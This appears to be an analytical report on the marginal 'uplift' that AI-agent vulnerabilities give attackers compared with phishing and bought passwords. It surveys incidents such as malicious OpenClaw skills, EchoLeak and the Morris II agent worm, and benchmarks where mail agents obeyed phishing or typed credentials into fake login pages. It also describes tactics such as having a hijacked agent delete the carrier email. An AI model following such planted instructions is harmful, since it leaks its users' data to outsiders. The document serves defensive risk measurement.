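It is harder to say how many people lost anything, because the attackers inflated the download figures to make their skills look popular. The number of malicious skills is also uncertain. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives 335, possibly because it relies on an earlier stage of the investigation. *After the Party* (2026), a study of the registry by Ting Zhang of Monash University and colleagues, found that three security scanners disagreed about 38% of the skills that all three had checked (23,702 of 61,990).

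Criminals have spread infostealers through fake programs and browser extensions for years, and could have attacked many of the same people that way. OpenClaw gave them a fast-growing registry with few checks and an agent that would carry out some of the steps for them. How much this helped them depends on how many victims would have refused to install an unknown program but trusted a skill, and no one has published that number.

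### Ordinary flaws in AI products

In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat product made by the sales software company Salesloft, to copy customer records from other companies' Salesforce databases. Google's threat researchers estimated that the campaign might have affected more than 700 organisations. The victims included the security companies Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Proofpoint. The thieves found the tokens by breaking into Salesloft's GitHub account and then Drift's cloud systems, so they didn't need to fool the chatbot. Tokens from any other product with the same access to Salesforce would have worked equally well.

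Langflow, a program for building AI agents, had a flaw in 2025 that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities that May, and attackers used it to add servers to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes similar attacks on LiteLLM, a gateway through which companies send requests to different AI models. After breaking in, attackers stole credentials and used the servers to mine cryptocurrency.

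These are conventional attacks on servers, so they belong in the baseline. AI can make such a server a more attractive target, because a gateway may hold keys to expensive AI services. People's conversations with AI models are also valuable to attackers, because they often contain code and passwords. Microsoft found malicious browser extensions that posed as AI assistants and reached nearly 900,000 installs. The extensions copied these conversations, but no agent acted against its user.

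| Incident | Role of the AI | Did the attack succeed? | Documented loss | Would an existing method have done the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, 2026 | Way in | Yes | Publishing credentials; about 4,000 downloads of a tampered version | Possibly; attackers stole Nx's credentials through an ordinary flaw |
| OpenClaw skills, 2026 | Partly the way in; users installed the skills themselves | Yes, on an unknown scale | Passwords, keys and wallet data; no reliable number of victims | For many victims, yes |
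| Nx, 2025 | Tool after entry | Yes | About 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims | Yes, though it might have found fewer secrets |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Intended tool after entry | No | None, according to Amazon | Yes |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | None | Yes | Customer records, possibly from more than 700 organisations | The thieves used one: stolen tokens |
| Langflow and LiteLLM, 2025–26 | None | Yes | Hijacked servers and stolen credentials; no total | The attackers used one: flaws in exposed servers |
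| Fake AI-assistant extensions, 2026 | Bait | Yes | AI conversations; nearly 900,000 installs | The attackers used one: malicious extensions |

In the two cases where attackers got in by fooling an agent or exploiting a user's trust in one, the targets were software projects and early adopters. Their agents can usually run code and often read text from strangers. Thousands of projects use the same products, and many publish their configuration. Suitable targets are probably much more common in this group than among companies that use an assistant only to summarise mail.

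### How much does silence show?

None of the surveys or incidents above includes a confirmed theft from a company through its mailbox assistant, the kind of attack that EchoLeak made possible. What this silence shows depends on how often such a theft would become public. If there have been N thefts, and each independently has a chance p of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them is

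(1 − p)^N

Suppose p is 1%. If there were 100 thefts, the chance of no reports would be 37%, so the lack of reports would be weak evidence against that many. With 500 thefts, the chance would be 0.7%. The lack of reports is therefore compatible with dozens of thefts but is fairly good evidence against many hundreds, unless p is much lower than 1% or most of the thefts belong to a few undiscovered campaigns.

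p is probably low. A hijacked agent acts through its user's own account, so its actions can look like normal work. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* quotes Microsoft's warning that manipulation through language may leave "little or no obvious trace" and that attempts can go unnoticed without proper logs. If the attacker also instructs the agent to delete the message that carried the instructions, an investigator may find only that somebody took the files. The breach might then enter the statistics as a case of stolen credentials or of unknown cause.

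The chance of discovery also varies with the attacker. An extortionist has to contact the victim, who then knows about the theft even if nobody can explain how it happened, whereas a spy has good reason to keep it secret. The lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence that criminals aren't exploiting AI agents than that intelligence services aren't.

The surveys also cover only the places researchers can easily search. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and outsiders cannot inspect private mail or company chats. Yet email was the main route Microsoft's testers observed for planting false information in an agent's memory. Microsoft screens 5.2 billion emails a day for malware and phishing. The number of planted instructions in those emails, and the share that led an agent to act, would be better evidence of the threat to companies than another scan of the web.

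Some of these researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in the findings. Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Proofpoint sell protection against the attacks they describe, and an article by Palo Alto's Unit 42 that calls indirect prompt injection "actively weaponized" also recommends the company's products. Google sells AI agents and has a reason to reassure customers. Findings that go against an organisation's commercial interest therefore deserve more weight. Proofpoint says it has seen little real use of the technique, and Nakibly and Babo, who work for the security company Radware, report that attacks on GitHub are rare. Google, by contrast, expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because agents are becoming more capable and criminals are automating their work.

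## When can an agent vulnerability do what existing methods cannot?

An agent vulnerability is a substitute for an existing method if it gets the attacker into the same places that a phishing email or a bought password would. Its uplift is then limited to what the attacker saves by switching, which is about $700 and some effort for an ordinary company account. A vulnerability is a complement if it reaches targets that other methods cannot, or makes one of those methods work better, and its uplift isn't limited to those savings.

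One way to tell a substitute from a complement is to consider how its value would change if phishing became much cheaper. A substitute would lose value because attackers would have less reason to use it, while a complement that builds on phishing would gain value because more attackers would have the stolen password it needs. In a 2024 demonstration, for example, a malicious email made Microsoft 365 Copilot give away login codes from the user's mailbox. A thief who already has the password needs such a code to pass the second login check.

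### Thirty-six attacks, almost all demonstrations

That attack is one of 36 collected by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. "Promptware" is their name for planted instructions that behave like malware inside an application built on a language model. They divide such an attack into seven stages, and their list of cases, which runs from February 2023 to January 2026, gives these totals:

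| Stage | What the attacker achieves | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The planted instructions reach the model | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model sets aside a rule that would have stopped it | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The instructions find out what data and tools the agent can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker can keep sending the agent new instructions | 2 |
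| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The agent leaks data, makes a payment or runs code | 36 |

Brodt and colleagues report that at least 21 of the attacks crossed four or more stages, though their breakdown by period adds up to 22. None crossed more than five. The share crossing at least four rose from none of the attacks in 2023 to 15 of the 21 attacks from 2025 and January 2026.

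The number of stages in an attack is a poor guide to how much a vulnerability adds to attackers' existing methods. EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack partly because the malicious email stays in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it, which Brodt and colleagues class as persistence, but an ordinary phishing email also stays in the mailbox until someone opens it.

None of the listed cases appear to have been crimes, though the paper doesn't give a count. Security researchers demonstrated 34 of the attacks, and a newspaper carried out another as a test of ChatGPT's search tool. In the remaining case, someone won a $47,000 cryptocurrency prize by persuading an AI agent called Freysa to hand it over, in a public game where players paid for each attempt. A note in the paper's references also mentions a cryptocurrency theft involving hidden text, but gives no details. The collection is good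 evidence of what is technically possible against commercial products, but it contains almost nothing about what criminals earn.

### No click and no login

The advantage people mention most often is that the victim doesn't have to click on anything. This is an advantage only over phishing, since bought passwords and flaws in internet-facing servers don't require a click either. Its size depends on how many people the attacker can target. With 200 employees, a phisher already has about a 94% chance of getting at least one click, so removing the need for a click adds at most six percentage points at that stage. If the attacker needs one particular director, the chance of a click is only 1.4%, so removing the need for one could help much more. The director may still have to ask the assistant a question that brings up the malicious email, as with EchoLeak.

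An agent also works inside a session that its user has already opened, so the attacker doesn't have to pass the login check. But criminals can already get past most second login checks. The phishing service Tycoon 2FA sits between the victim and the real login page, passes on the password and the code, and keeps the session token that the page returns. According to Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026), customers with little technical skill could rent it for a few hundred dollars a month. The software company Elastic reports that, at its peak, the service accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked and reached more than 500,000 organisations a month.

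A stolen session can also be more useful to an attacker than a hijacked agent. With a stolen session, the attacker can browse the mailbox and come back the next day, while an attack like EchoLeak returns only what the assistant includes in its answer. Some of the promptware attacks reduce this advantage by writing instructions into the agent's long-term memory, where they affect every later conversation.

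A flaw in a browser agent is a clearer example of a vulnerability that complements existing methods. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at Manifold Security found that any installed browser extension could forge a click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had let the agent act without asking, this happened silently. Criminals already distribute malicious extensions, and this flaw would let such an extension use the agent's access as well as its own.

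### One text, many readers

Brodt and colleagues point out that a single planted text can compromise every user whose agent reads it, with no extra work for the attacker. Criminals have long been able to do something similar by planting malicious code in a website. Thieves used this method to copy the card details of British Airways customers in 2018 and to steal $120 million in cryptocurrency from users of the BadgerDAO platform in 2021.

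Agents make it easier for an attacker to plant an attack in a web page. Malicious code runs only if the attacker has broken into the site or found a flaw in the way it handles visitors' input, but an agent may follow instructions in an ordinary comment or product review, which anyone can post. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a related weakness in agents that browse the web. These agents typically number the buttons and links on a page in order, so an attacker can predict the numbers and use them to make the agent click on the wrong thing. The researchers confirmed the weakness in three products, including Claude in Chrome, and compared it to cross-site scripting, an established way of planting code in web pages.

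A hijacked agent could also spread the attack to other agents. In the Morris II demonstration of 2024, an email assistant copied the malicious instructions into its outgoing messages, where other assistants would read them. Criminals who take over a mailbox already send phishing emails to the owner's contacts, but a worm that spreads between agents could move much faster because no one has to fall for an email.

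How much the spreading adds depends on R, the average number of further agents that each hijacked agent infects. If R is below 1 and stays constant, one initial success leads to a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

hijacked agents. Suppose an infected assistant writes to 50 people and 1% of them use an agent that the message can hijack. R is then 0.5, and the worm only doubles the attacker's reach. At 1.8%, R is 0.9 and the total is ten. At 2% or more, the worm could keep growing until it runs out of new targets or someone stops it. Spreading between agents is therefore worth little while vulnerable agents are rare, but could become valuable quite suddenly as companies adopt the same products.

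### Cover and search

When a hijacked agent opens a file, the log shows the legitimate user's name, as it does when a thief uses a stolen session token. But the thief may connect from an unfamiliar device or country, and Okta notes that some security services detect the reuse of a token. The agent runs where it normally does, so it doesn't trigger those alerts. An attacker who remotely controls an employee's own computer can avoid them in a similar way. If the company records what its agent reads, investigators may also find the attacker's instructions word for word, which is evidence a password thief would not leave.

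Agent vulnerabilities may give attackers a more distinctive advantage in getting data out. Brodt and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which the model reads confidential data and encodes it in output that the company's controls don't stop. In one case, researchers bought a lapsed web domain for $5 and used it to receive customer records, because Salesforce's agent still trusted the domain.

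An agent can also search thousands of documents and pick out the few worth stealing. A thief could instead copy the whole collection and search it later with another AI model, but copying that much may attract attention. However, a thief with a stolen session can ask the company's assistant to do the search even if the assistant has no vulnerability, so for that thief the benefit comes from the company having installed an assistant.

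### When ordinary phishing reaches an agent

Some attacks need no instructions written for an AI. In March 2026, *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested how mail agents respond to emails designed to fool people. Eleven models decided whether to follow the links in an email or block it, for 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. Each model judged every email under ten system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives an agent), for a total of 220,000 decisions.

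How many phishing emails the models let through depended heavily on the system prompt. On average, they let through 7% when told to put security first and 55% when told to work efficiently. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were under 1% and 97%. But the instructions to put security first also led the models to block 57% of the legitimate emails, which would make a mail agent nearly useless.

More precise instructions helped until the attacker adapted. Litvak told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain in the link. The models then caught 84.6% of ordinary phishing emails, but only 43.1% of a set of 73 in which the domains matched. An attacker can make them match by registering a domain for about $10 a year. The models' explanations usually cited the match as evidence that the email was genuine.

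Newer agents handle old phishing emails well. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested six agents on emails from public collections, and the agents detected every email and complied with none. The researchers then had an AI system revise its method of writing phishing emails based on how the agents responded. Four of nine further agents detected the resulting emails less than 10% of the time and obeyed them more than 45% of the time. Other agents did much better, and Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email in the main comparison between agents. Agents recognised urgent or authoritative emails more easily than friendly requests that seemed to continue existing work. A criminal may therefore need different emails for agents than for people, which adds some work.

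Tan and colleagues scored the agents' chosen actions but did not carry them out. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) recorded what agents typed into fake login pages in a closed test environment. All seven models gave away account data in some runs, even when the user had asked them only to sort an inbox. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed 363 scam websites, found that agents were more cautious with credentials. They went ahead with 28% of the payment scams but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a wallet. The results are compatible, because *CredLeakBench* used imitation login pages for services whose passwords the agents already held, while every site in *ScamWorld* showed a visible sign of fraud.

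These cases meet the definition of an agent vulnerability, since an outsider gets the agent to act against its user. But the attacker's method is ordinary phishing, and the same email might have fooled the user, so not every success should count as uplift. Litvak cites studies in which people fell for 9% to 20% of simulated phishing. Out of 1,000 such emails, people would fall for 90 to 200 and an agent with the efficiency prompt for about 550, which is 350 to 460 more. An agent with the security prompt would fall for about 70, so attackers would do worse than if they had targeted people directly.

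A company can use that comparison to decide whether to give its email to an agent. A company that already has an agent and is considering changing the agent's instructions should compare the agent before and after the change. Either way, the count should include only the difference between the two options, and only for email that the agent handles without a person checking.

The human figure is the weakest part of this estimate. Verizon's median click rate is 1.4%, far below 9%, and nobody tested people on Litvak's emails. An AI wrote those emails around real malicious links chosen to be hard to detect. The legitimate emails were also unusually easy to recognize, because 98.4% of them had matching domains. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails without matching domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72.

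### What happened after chip cards

When defenders block one method of attack, attackers may switch to another, which criminologists call displacement. This can make a worthless vulnerability valuable, even though the vulnerability itself hasn't changed. Suppose an attacker expects to make $100 from a target by phishing, $60 by hijacking its agent and $20 by any other means. The agent vulnerability gives the attacker no uplift, because phishing makes more money. If the target becomes immune to phishing, the uplift rises to $40, because the next best method makes only $20.

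Data on payment card fraud provide evidence that criminals switch methods when one becomes harder. Chips make cards hard to counterfeit but don't protect purchases made online or by phone. US payment companies began moving to chip cards on a large scale in 2015. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu) reports that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total fraud per dollar spent hardly changed.

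Part of that increase came from people buying more online. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) gives fraud rates that imply remote payments grew by about 11%, which would account for nearly $0.4 billion of the extra remote fraud. The other $0.8 billion or so is almost exactly the amount by which in-person fraud fell. That match is partly luck, so it is weaker evidence of complete displacement than it appears. A study from the Kansas City Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, shows that remote fraud on debit cards was already rising before the change. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, it rose from $14.30 per $10,000 spent in 2013 to $16.90 in 2015, then by less than $2 over the next two years.

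The Kansas City Fed suggests two reasons why remote debit-card fraud did not surge. American shops and banks already had fairly good defences against online fraud, and criminals could still use counterfeit cards, because they could copy the magnetic stripe and many cards didn't require a PIN. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found that the rate of counterfeit fraud had not declined for debit cards on the larger networks.

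Britain blocked counterfeiting more thoroughly. Counterfeit card fraud fell from £47.6 million in 2010 to £24.2 million in 2017, but total card fraud rose by 55%, driven mainly by remote purchases. Spending grew even faster, so fraud per pound spent fell slightly. Online banking fraud more than doubled between 2011 and 2017. Remote card fraud fell in 2017, which the industry attributed to better screening and authentication. In France, it had begun to fall a year earlier as more banks and shops adopted stronger online checks. Fraudsters had moved to remote purchases, which were weakly protected and growing fast, and fraud there fell when defenders improved protection.

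### Passkeys and the next route

Passkeys and physical security keys could reduce login theft, as chips reduced card counterfeiting. Okta, which sells such a product, says phishing services like Tycoon 2FA cannot defeat them. If most companies adopted these logins, hijacking an agent that is already logged in would become more attractive compared with stealing logins.

But attackers may turn to other existing methods first, and some already have. eSentire's *Tycoon 2FA Operators Adopt OAuth Device Code Phishing* (2026) describes how, less than two months after the March 2026 operation against Tycoon 2FA, its operators were running campaigns with a different technique, device-code phishing. Device-code login is meant for televisions and other devices without a keyboard. The device shows a code, and the owner enters it on a phone or computer to approve the login. An attacker can request a code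 and persuade an employee to enter it on Microsoft's genuine page. Microsoft then gives the attacker access to the employee's account.

A passkey doesn't prevent this, because the employee really is logging in to Microsoft. PhishingBox's *The Code You Didn’t Ask For* explains that proving one's identity and granting access are separate acts, and that most defences protect only the first. According to the security company Brandefense, the access can be renewed for up to 90 days by default and often survives a password change, which is more than most agent exploits offer. The method is also spreading quickly. ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026) reports Push Security's finding that the number of such phishing pages had grown about 37.5 times, though possibly from a very small base.

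In the example above, if device-code phishing is worth $55 to the attacker, making the target immune to older kinds of phishing raises the uplift of the agent vulnerability from zero to only $5. This is a strong reason not to expect a rush to attack agents as soon as passkeys become common. It is a weaker reason over several years, because administrators can block device-code logins for employees who don't need them and tighten the rules for resetting passwords by phone. Each time a company closes another route, the attacker's alternatives to hijacking its agent get worse.

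### Three kinds of target

At a small firm whose employees reuse passwords and have no second login check, an agent vulnerability is mostly a substitute for existing methods. It matters more if the agent can pay bills, because a criminal might get money directly instead of having to extort it. Even then, the right comparison is with sending the owner a fake invoice. Planted text that works on thousands of similar firms could also reach businesses too small for anyone to attack individually.

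At a firm with passkeys, fast patching and strict help-desk rules, the same vulnerability can complement existing methods. The attacker's remaining options are expensive or indirect, such as an undisclosed software flaw or a break-in at a supplier. The supplier route can work, and the Salesloft Drift thieves used it to reach several security companies. If that route is unavailable, an agent that reads outside email and can open confidential files may be the easiest way in. A firm this careful about logins may also restrict its agent, so the most valuable targets for agent exploits are firms that have secured their logins but not restricted their agents.

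A state spying on a ministry can often get in without the agent, and politically motivated groups already use device-code phishing. The agent could still help the spies reach a particular official who never clicks on links, or let them search for one subject without an unusual login. But they need access that lasts for months unnoticed, so the vulnerability adds most if the official's agent reads outside messages, has a long-term memory and leaves few logs. It adds nothing if the ministry keeps agents away from sensitive files.

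## What can biosecurity uplift studies teach about agent vulnerabilities?

For several years, biosecurity researchers have run experiments to test whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon more than the internet already does. They usually assign participants at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Both groups attempt steps towards a weapon, or harmless work that takes similar skills, and the difference in their results is the marginal uplift.

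Tests of AI agents rarely include such a comparison, because no second team attacks the same target with phishing and bought passwords.

### Attack plans on paper

The best-known early trials used models that are now obsolete. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, had 12 teams of three plan a biological attack while playing roles such as a doomsday cult. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023. After seven weeks, experts in biology and security rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Teams with AI averaged 3.30, and teams without it averaged 3.52. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

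Team skill seemed to matter much more than access to AI. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with unusual backgrounds, all with access to AI. Two of them knew little about biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at bypassing a model's safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all. But its chat logs showed that this result came mainly from reading academic papers carefully, and it was also scored more leniently. With only 12 teams in the main comparison, differences this large between teams could easily have hidden a modest effect of AI.

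OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Each participant answered written questions about five stages of making and releasing a biological agent. The biologists with AI used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a 10-point accuracy scale, biologists with AI scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with AI scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI also noted that information alone isn't enough to make a weapon.

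### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which tested whether beginners could do the practical work. In summer 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. 77 of them could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Participants were not taught how to do the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together, these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

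| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62; P = 0.759 |
| Grew the cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Grew the cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Success at a typical task, estimated by a model fitted afterwards | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

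The main result is compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by anything from a quarter to 2.6. By a rough calculation, that range runs from a drop of nine percentage points to a rise of six. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

The trial was imprecise because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Forecasters had also overestimated how many people would succeed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists beforehand. According to Hong and colleagues, the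 forecast success rates were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

AI did seem to help people get further. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and that group finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier than the other group. But many participants who got further still didn't finish, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

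The effect was much larger on work that people can do entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The commentary *Novice Uplift?* puts their accuracy at about 17% with AI and 5% without, a gain of about 12 percentage points. Beginners with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

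If an AI agent often obeys an attacker's instructions, that is more like a good score on Zhang and colleagues' tests than like a finished virus, because it doesn't by itself show that the attacker can achieve their goal.

### Was practical skill the obstacle?

A reanalysis by researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio has weakened the conclusion many people drew from Hong and colleagues' trial, that beginners fail because they lack practical skill, which a chatbot cannot supply.

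In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a stock and then join them. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most failed at the bench work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports from the laboratory notebooks that many people requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the bench work was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

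The AI models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models might therefore find more uplift. Other researchers doubt for different reasons that inexperience offers much protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. That case shows that a determined person can acquire such skills, but not how often people who try succeed.

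### Marginal risk in six steps

Even without a trial, researchers can set out what they would need to know. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for judging what a technology adds to existing risks. The method was designed for AI models that anyone can download, but it also works for a flaw in an AI assistant that reads a company's email.

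| Step | What to establish | Example for a mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat identification | Who would do what, and with what resources | A criminal with a few thousand dollars emails instructions to the assistant to steal files for extortion |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm already happens without the technology | How often such criminals steal files from similar firms by phishing or with bought passwords |
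| 3. Existing defences | What already prevents the harm | Mail filters, and limits on which files the assistant can open |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What the technology adds, given steps 2 and 3 | How many more thefts occur, or how much cheaper they become, when the criminal can also use the flaw |
| 5. Ease of defence | How well defenders could respond to the new risk | How quickly the vendor can block the attack, and whether rewording it defeats the repair |
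| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Whether phishing will keep working, and whether other flaws open the same files |

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to examine seven studies of AI misuse and found that six were incomplete. A study of AI-written phishing, for instance, might describe the threat well but not cover whether existing mail filters would stop the messages. Security researchers who demonstrate an attack on an agent usually cover step 1 and part of step 5. Their work can still be sound, but it doesn't establish the marginal risk.

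In 2024, for example, Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of attackers using downloadable models to find software vulnerabilities. They judged it to be low because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that criminals were succeeding with the models. They also stated their assumptions, including that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Because they did, readers can see which part of the conclusion needs new evidence now that Claude Mythos Preview has discovered thousands of zero-days.

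The method doesn't weigh risks against benefits, a limitation the paper acknowledges. A company could use it to estimate how many extra thefts to expect from using an assistant, but not to decide whether the time the assistant saves is worth them. It also covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of marginal risk to cyberattacks. It divides an attack into seven steps, from gathering information about the target to the final theft or damage, and grades the evidence that AI helps with each. The grades range from no known effect to large-scale use by real attackers. A similar scale would be useful for agent vulnerabilities because it separates demonstrations from real attacks at each step. Guo and colleagues found that most incident reports describe the final damage but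 not how the attacker achieved it, so it is often unclear what AI contributed. Any similar study would face the same problem.

### What counts as "material uplift"?

AI companies use the idea of uplift in their safety frameworks, which set out when a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has collected its members' thresholds for cyberattacks. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Microsoft's refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with low to medium skills.

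These thresholds sensibly name an actor and exclude help that the actor could get elsewhere. But they don't define how much uplift is material, and the Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement. The Forum also leaves open how to weigh a small improvement for many beginners against a large improvement for one attacker. Meta instead specifies an outcome, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. Testers can check for such an outcome more easily than they can agree on what counts as "meaningful" uplift.

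These thresholds all concern AI that helps an attacker, so a developer could stay below every one of them and still sell an agent that outsiders can hijack. A similar threshold for agent vulnerabilities could specify an attacker, an existing method to compare against, and a number. For example, a flaw might count as significant if it lets a criminal who attacks in bulk get into an ordinary company account for less than the $700 that access brokers charge.

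### What carries over

The control group is the most useful thing to borrow from biosecurity uplift studies. CAISI's best attack made an agent carry out a harmful task 81% of the time. The vulnerability would add one percentage point if a phisher with the same time and money could do the same harm 80% of the time, but 76 points if the phisher succeeded 5% of the time. We can't tell which is the case from the 81% figure alone.

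Researchers also need to specify the kind of attacker they are studying. Hong and colleagues' result is about beginners working alone, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run. A test of agent vulnerabilities would also tell us only about the kind of attacker tested. Professional security testers may gain little from a flaw because they are already skilled at other methods. A beginner who rents a ready-made injection tool might gain much more, or might not know what to do with the stolen files.

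The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. The weakest stage, or bottleneck, matters most only because it has the most room to improve. Raising a stage's success rate from 90% to 100% increases the total by a ninth, while raising it from 10% to 100% increases the total tenfold.

A limit on capacity works differently. Suppose a gang can negotiate with only ten victims a month and already breaks into ten firms a month. An agent vulnerability that doubles its break-ins adds nothing to its income unless the new victims are richer or the gang hires more negotiators. Interviews and seized records might reveal such limits, but a test that ends when the data leaves the company would not. Rodriguez and colleagues' work with the notebooks also shows why testers should record what attackers did at each stage, since final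 results alone can mislead testers about where the bottleneck is.

### What doesn't carry over

In a biosecurity trial, AI is the participant's tool, so researchers can give it to one person and withhold it from another. An agent vulnerability is part of the target, so researchers have to vary the organisation under attack instead. They can compare a company whose agent has the flaw with one whose agent doesn't, which shows how much the flaw helps attackers. They can also compare a company that has an agent with one that has none, which shows how much the agent itself helps attackers, including those who log in with a stolen password.

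Biosecurity researchers also need artificial tasks because real attacks are rare. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, 36 of which used a biological weapon. Verizon, by contrast, collected records of more than 22,000 data breaches in a single year. Researchers can therefore learn about agent vulnerabilities from real losses, even though hijacked agents are hard to detect.

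A vendor could, for example, release a new agent to a randomly chosen half of the companies that want it and to the rest a year later. Researchers would compare all data thefts in the two groups during that year, whatever their apparent cause. A theft through the agent would count even if investigators blamed a stolen password, provided that the company noticed the theft. If 5% of companies without the agent and 6% of those with it suffered a theft, the study would need about 8,100 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for a laboratory experiment but feasible for a vendor with a popular product.

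Attackers can also switch methods and victims, whereas participants in a biosecurity trial have one fixed task. A study of agent vulnerabilities can account for switching methods by letting the control group use any existing method, but it needs more than one possible target to account for switching victims.

The last difference is how the harm adds up. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of the Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, defines real uplift as raising a beginner's skills to the point of competence. That suits biological weapons, because a single competent attacker could cause a catastrophe, while many slightly better but still incompetent ones might cause no harm. It would be a poor definition for agent vulnerabilities, because a flaw could raise the share of firms that suffer a theft from 2.0% to 2.1% without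 making any attacker noticeably more competent. Among a million firms, that would mean 1,000 more thefts, which at $10,000 each would cost $10 million.

### A trial with red teams

Researchers could measure the uplift from an agent vulnerability directly by using red teams, which are groups of security specialists who attack an organisation with its permission. The researchers would build pairs of simulated companies with similar staff, defences and files, and install the same AI agent in both companies of each pair. The agent would have the vulnerability in one company and be patched in the other.

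Each team would get the same number of hours and the same budget for both companies. Teams could phish the staff, exploit ordinary software flaws or buy passwords from the organisers at market prices. The goal would be a complete crime, such as stealing a particular set of contracts or getting a false invoice paid. The organisers would tell each team which agent had the patch, because time wasted on an exploit that no longer worked would make the existing methods look less effective than they are.

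Every team should attack one company of each kind, in random order. In the RAND study, the differences between teams were larger than any effect of AI, and comparing each team with itself would remove most of those differences. The two companies would need different passwords and layouts, or the teams would do better at the second because they had seen the first.

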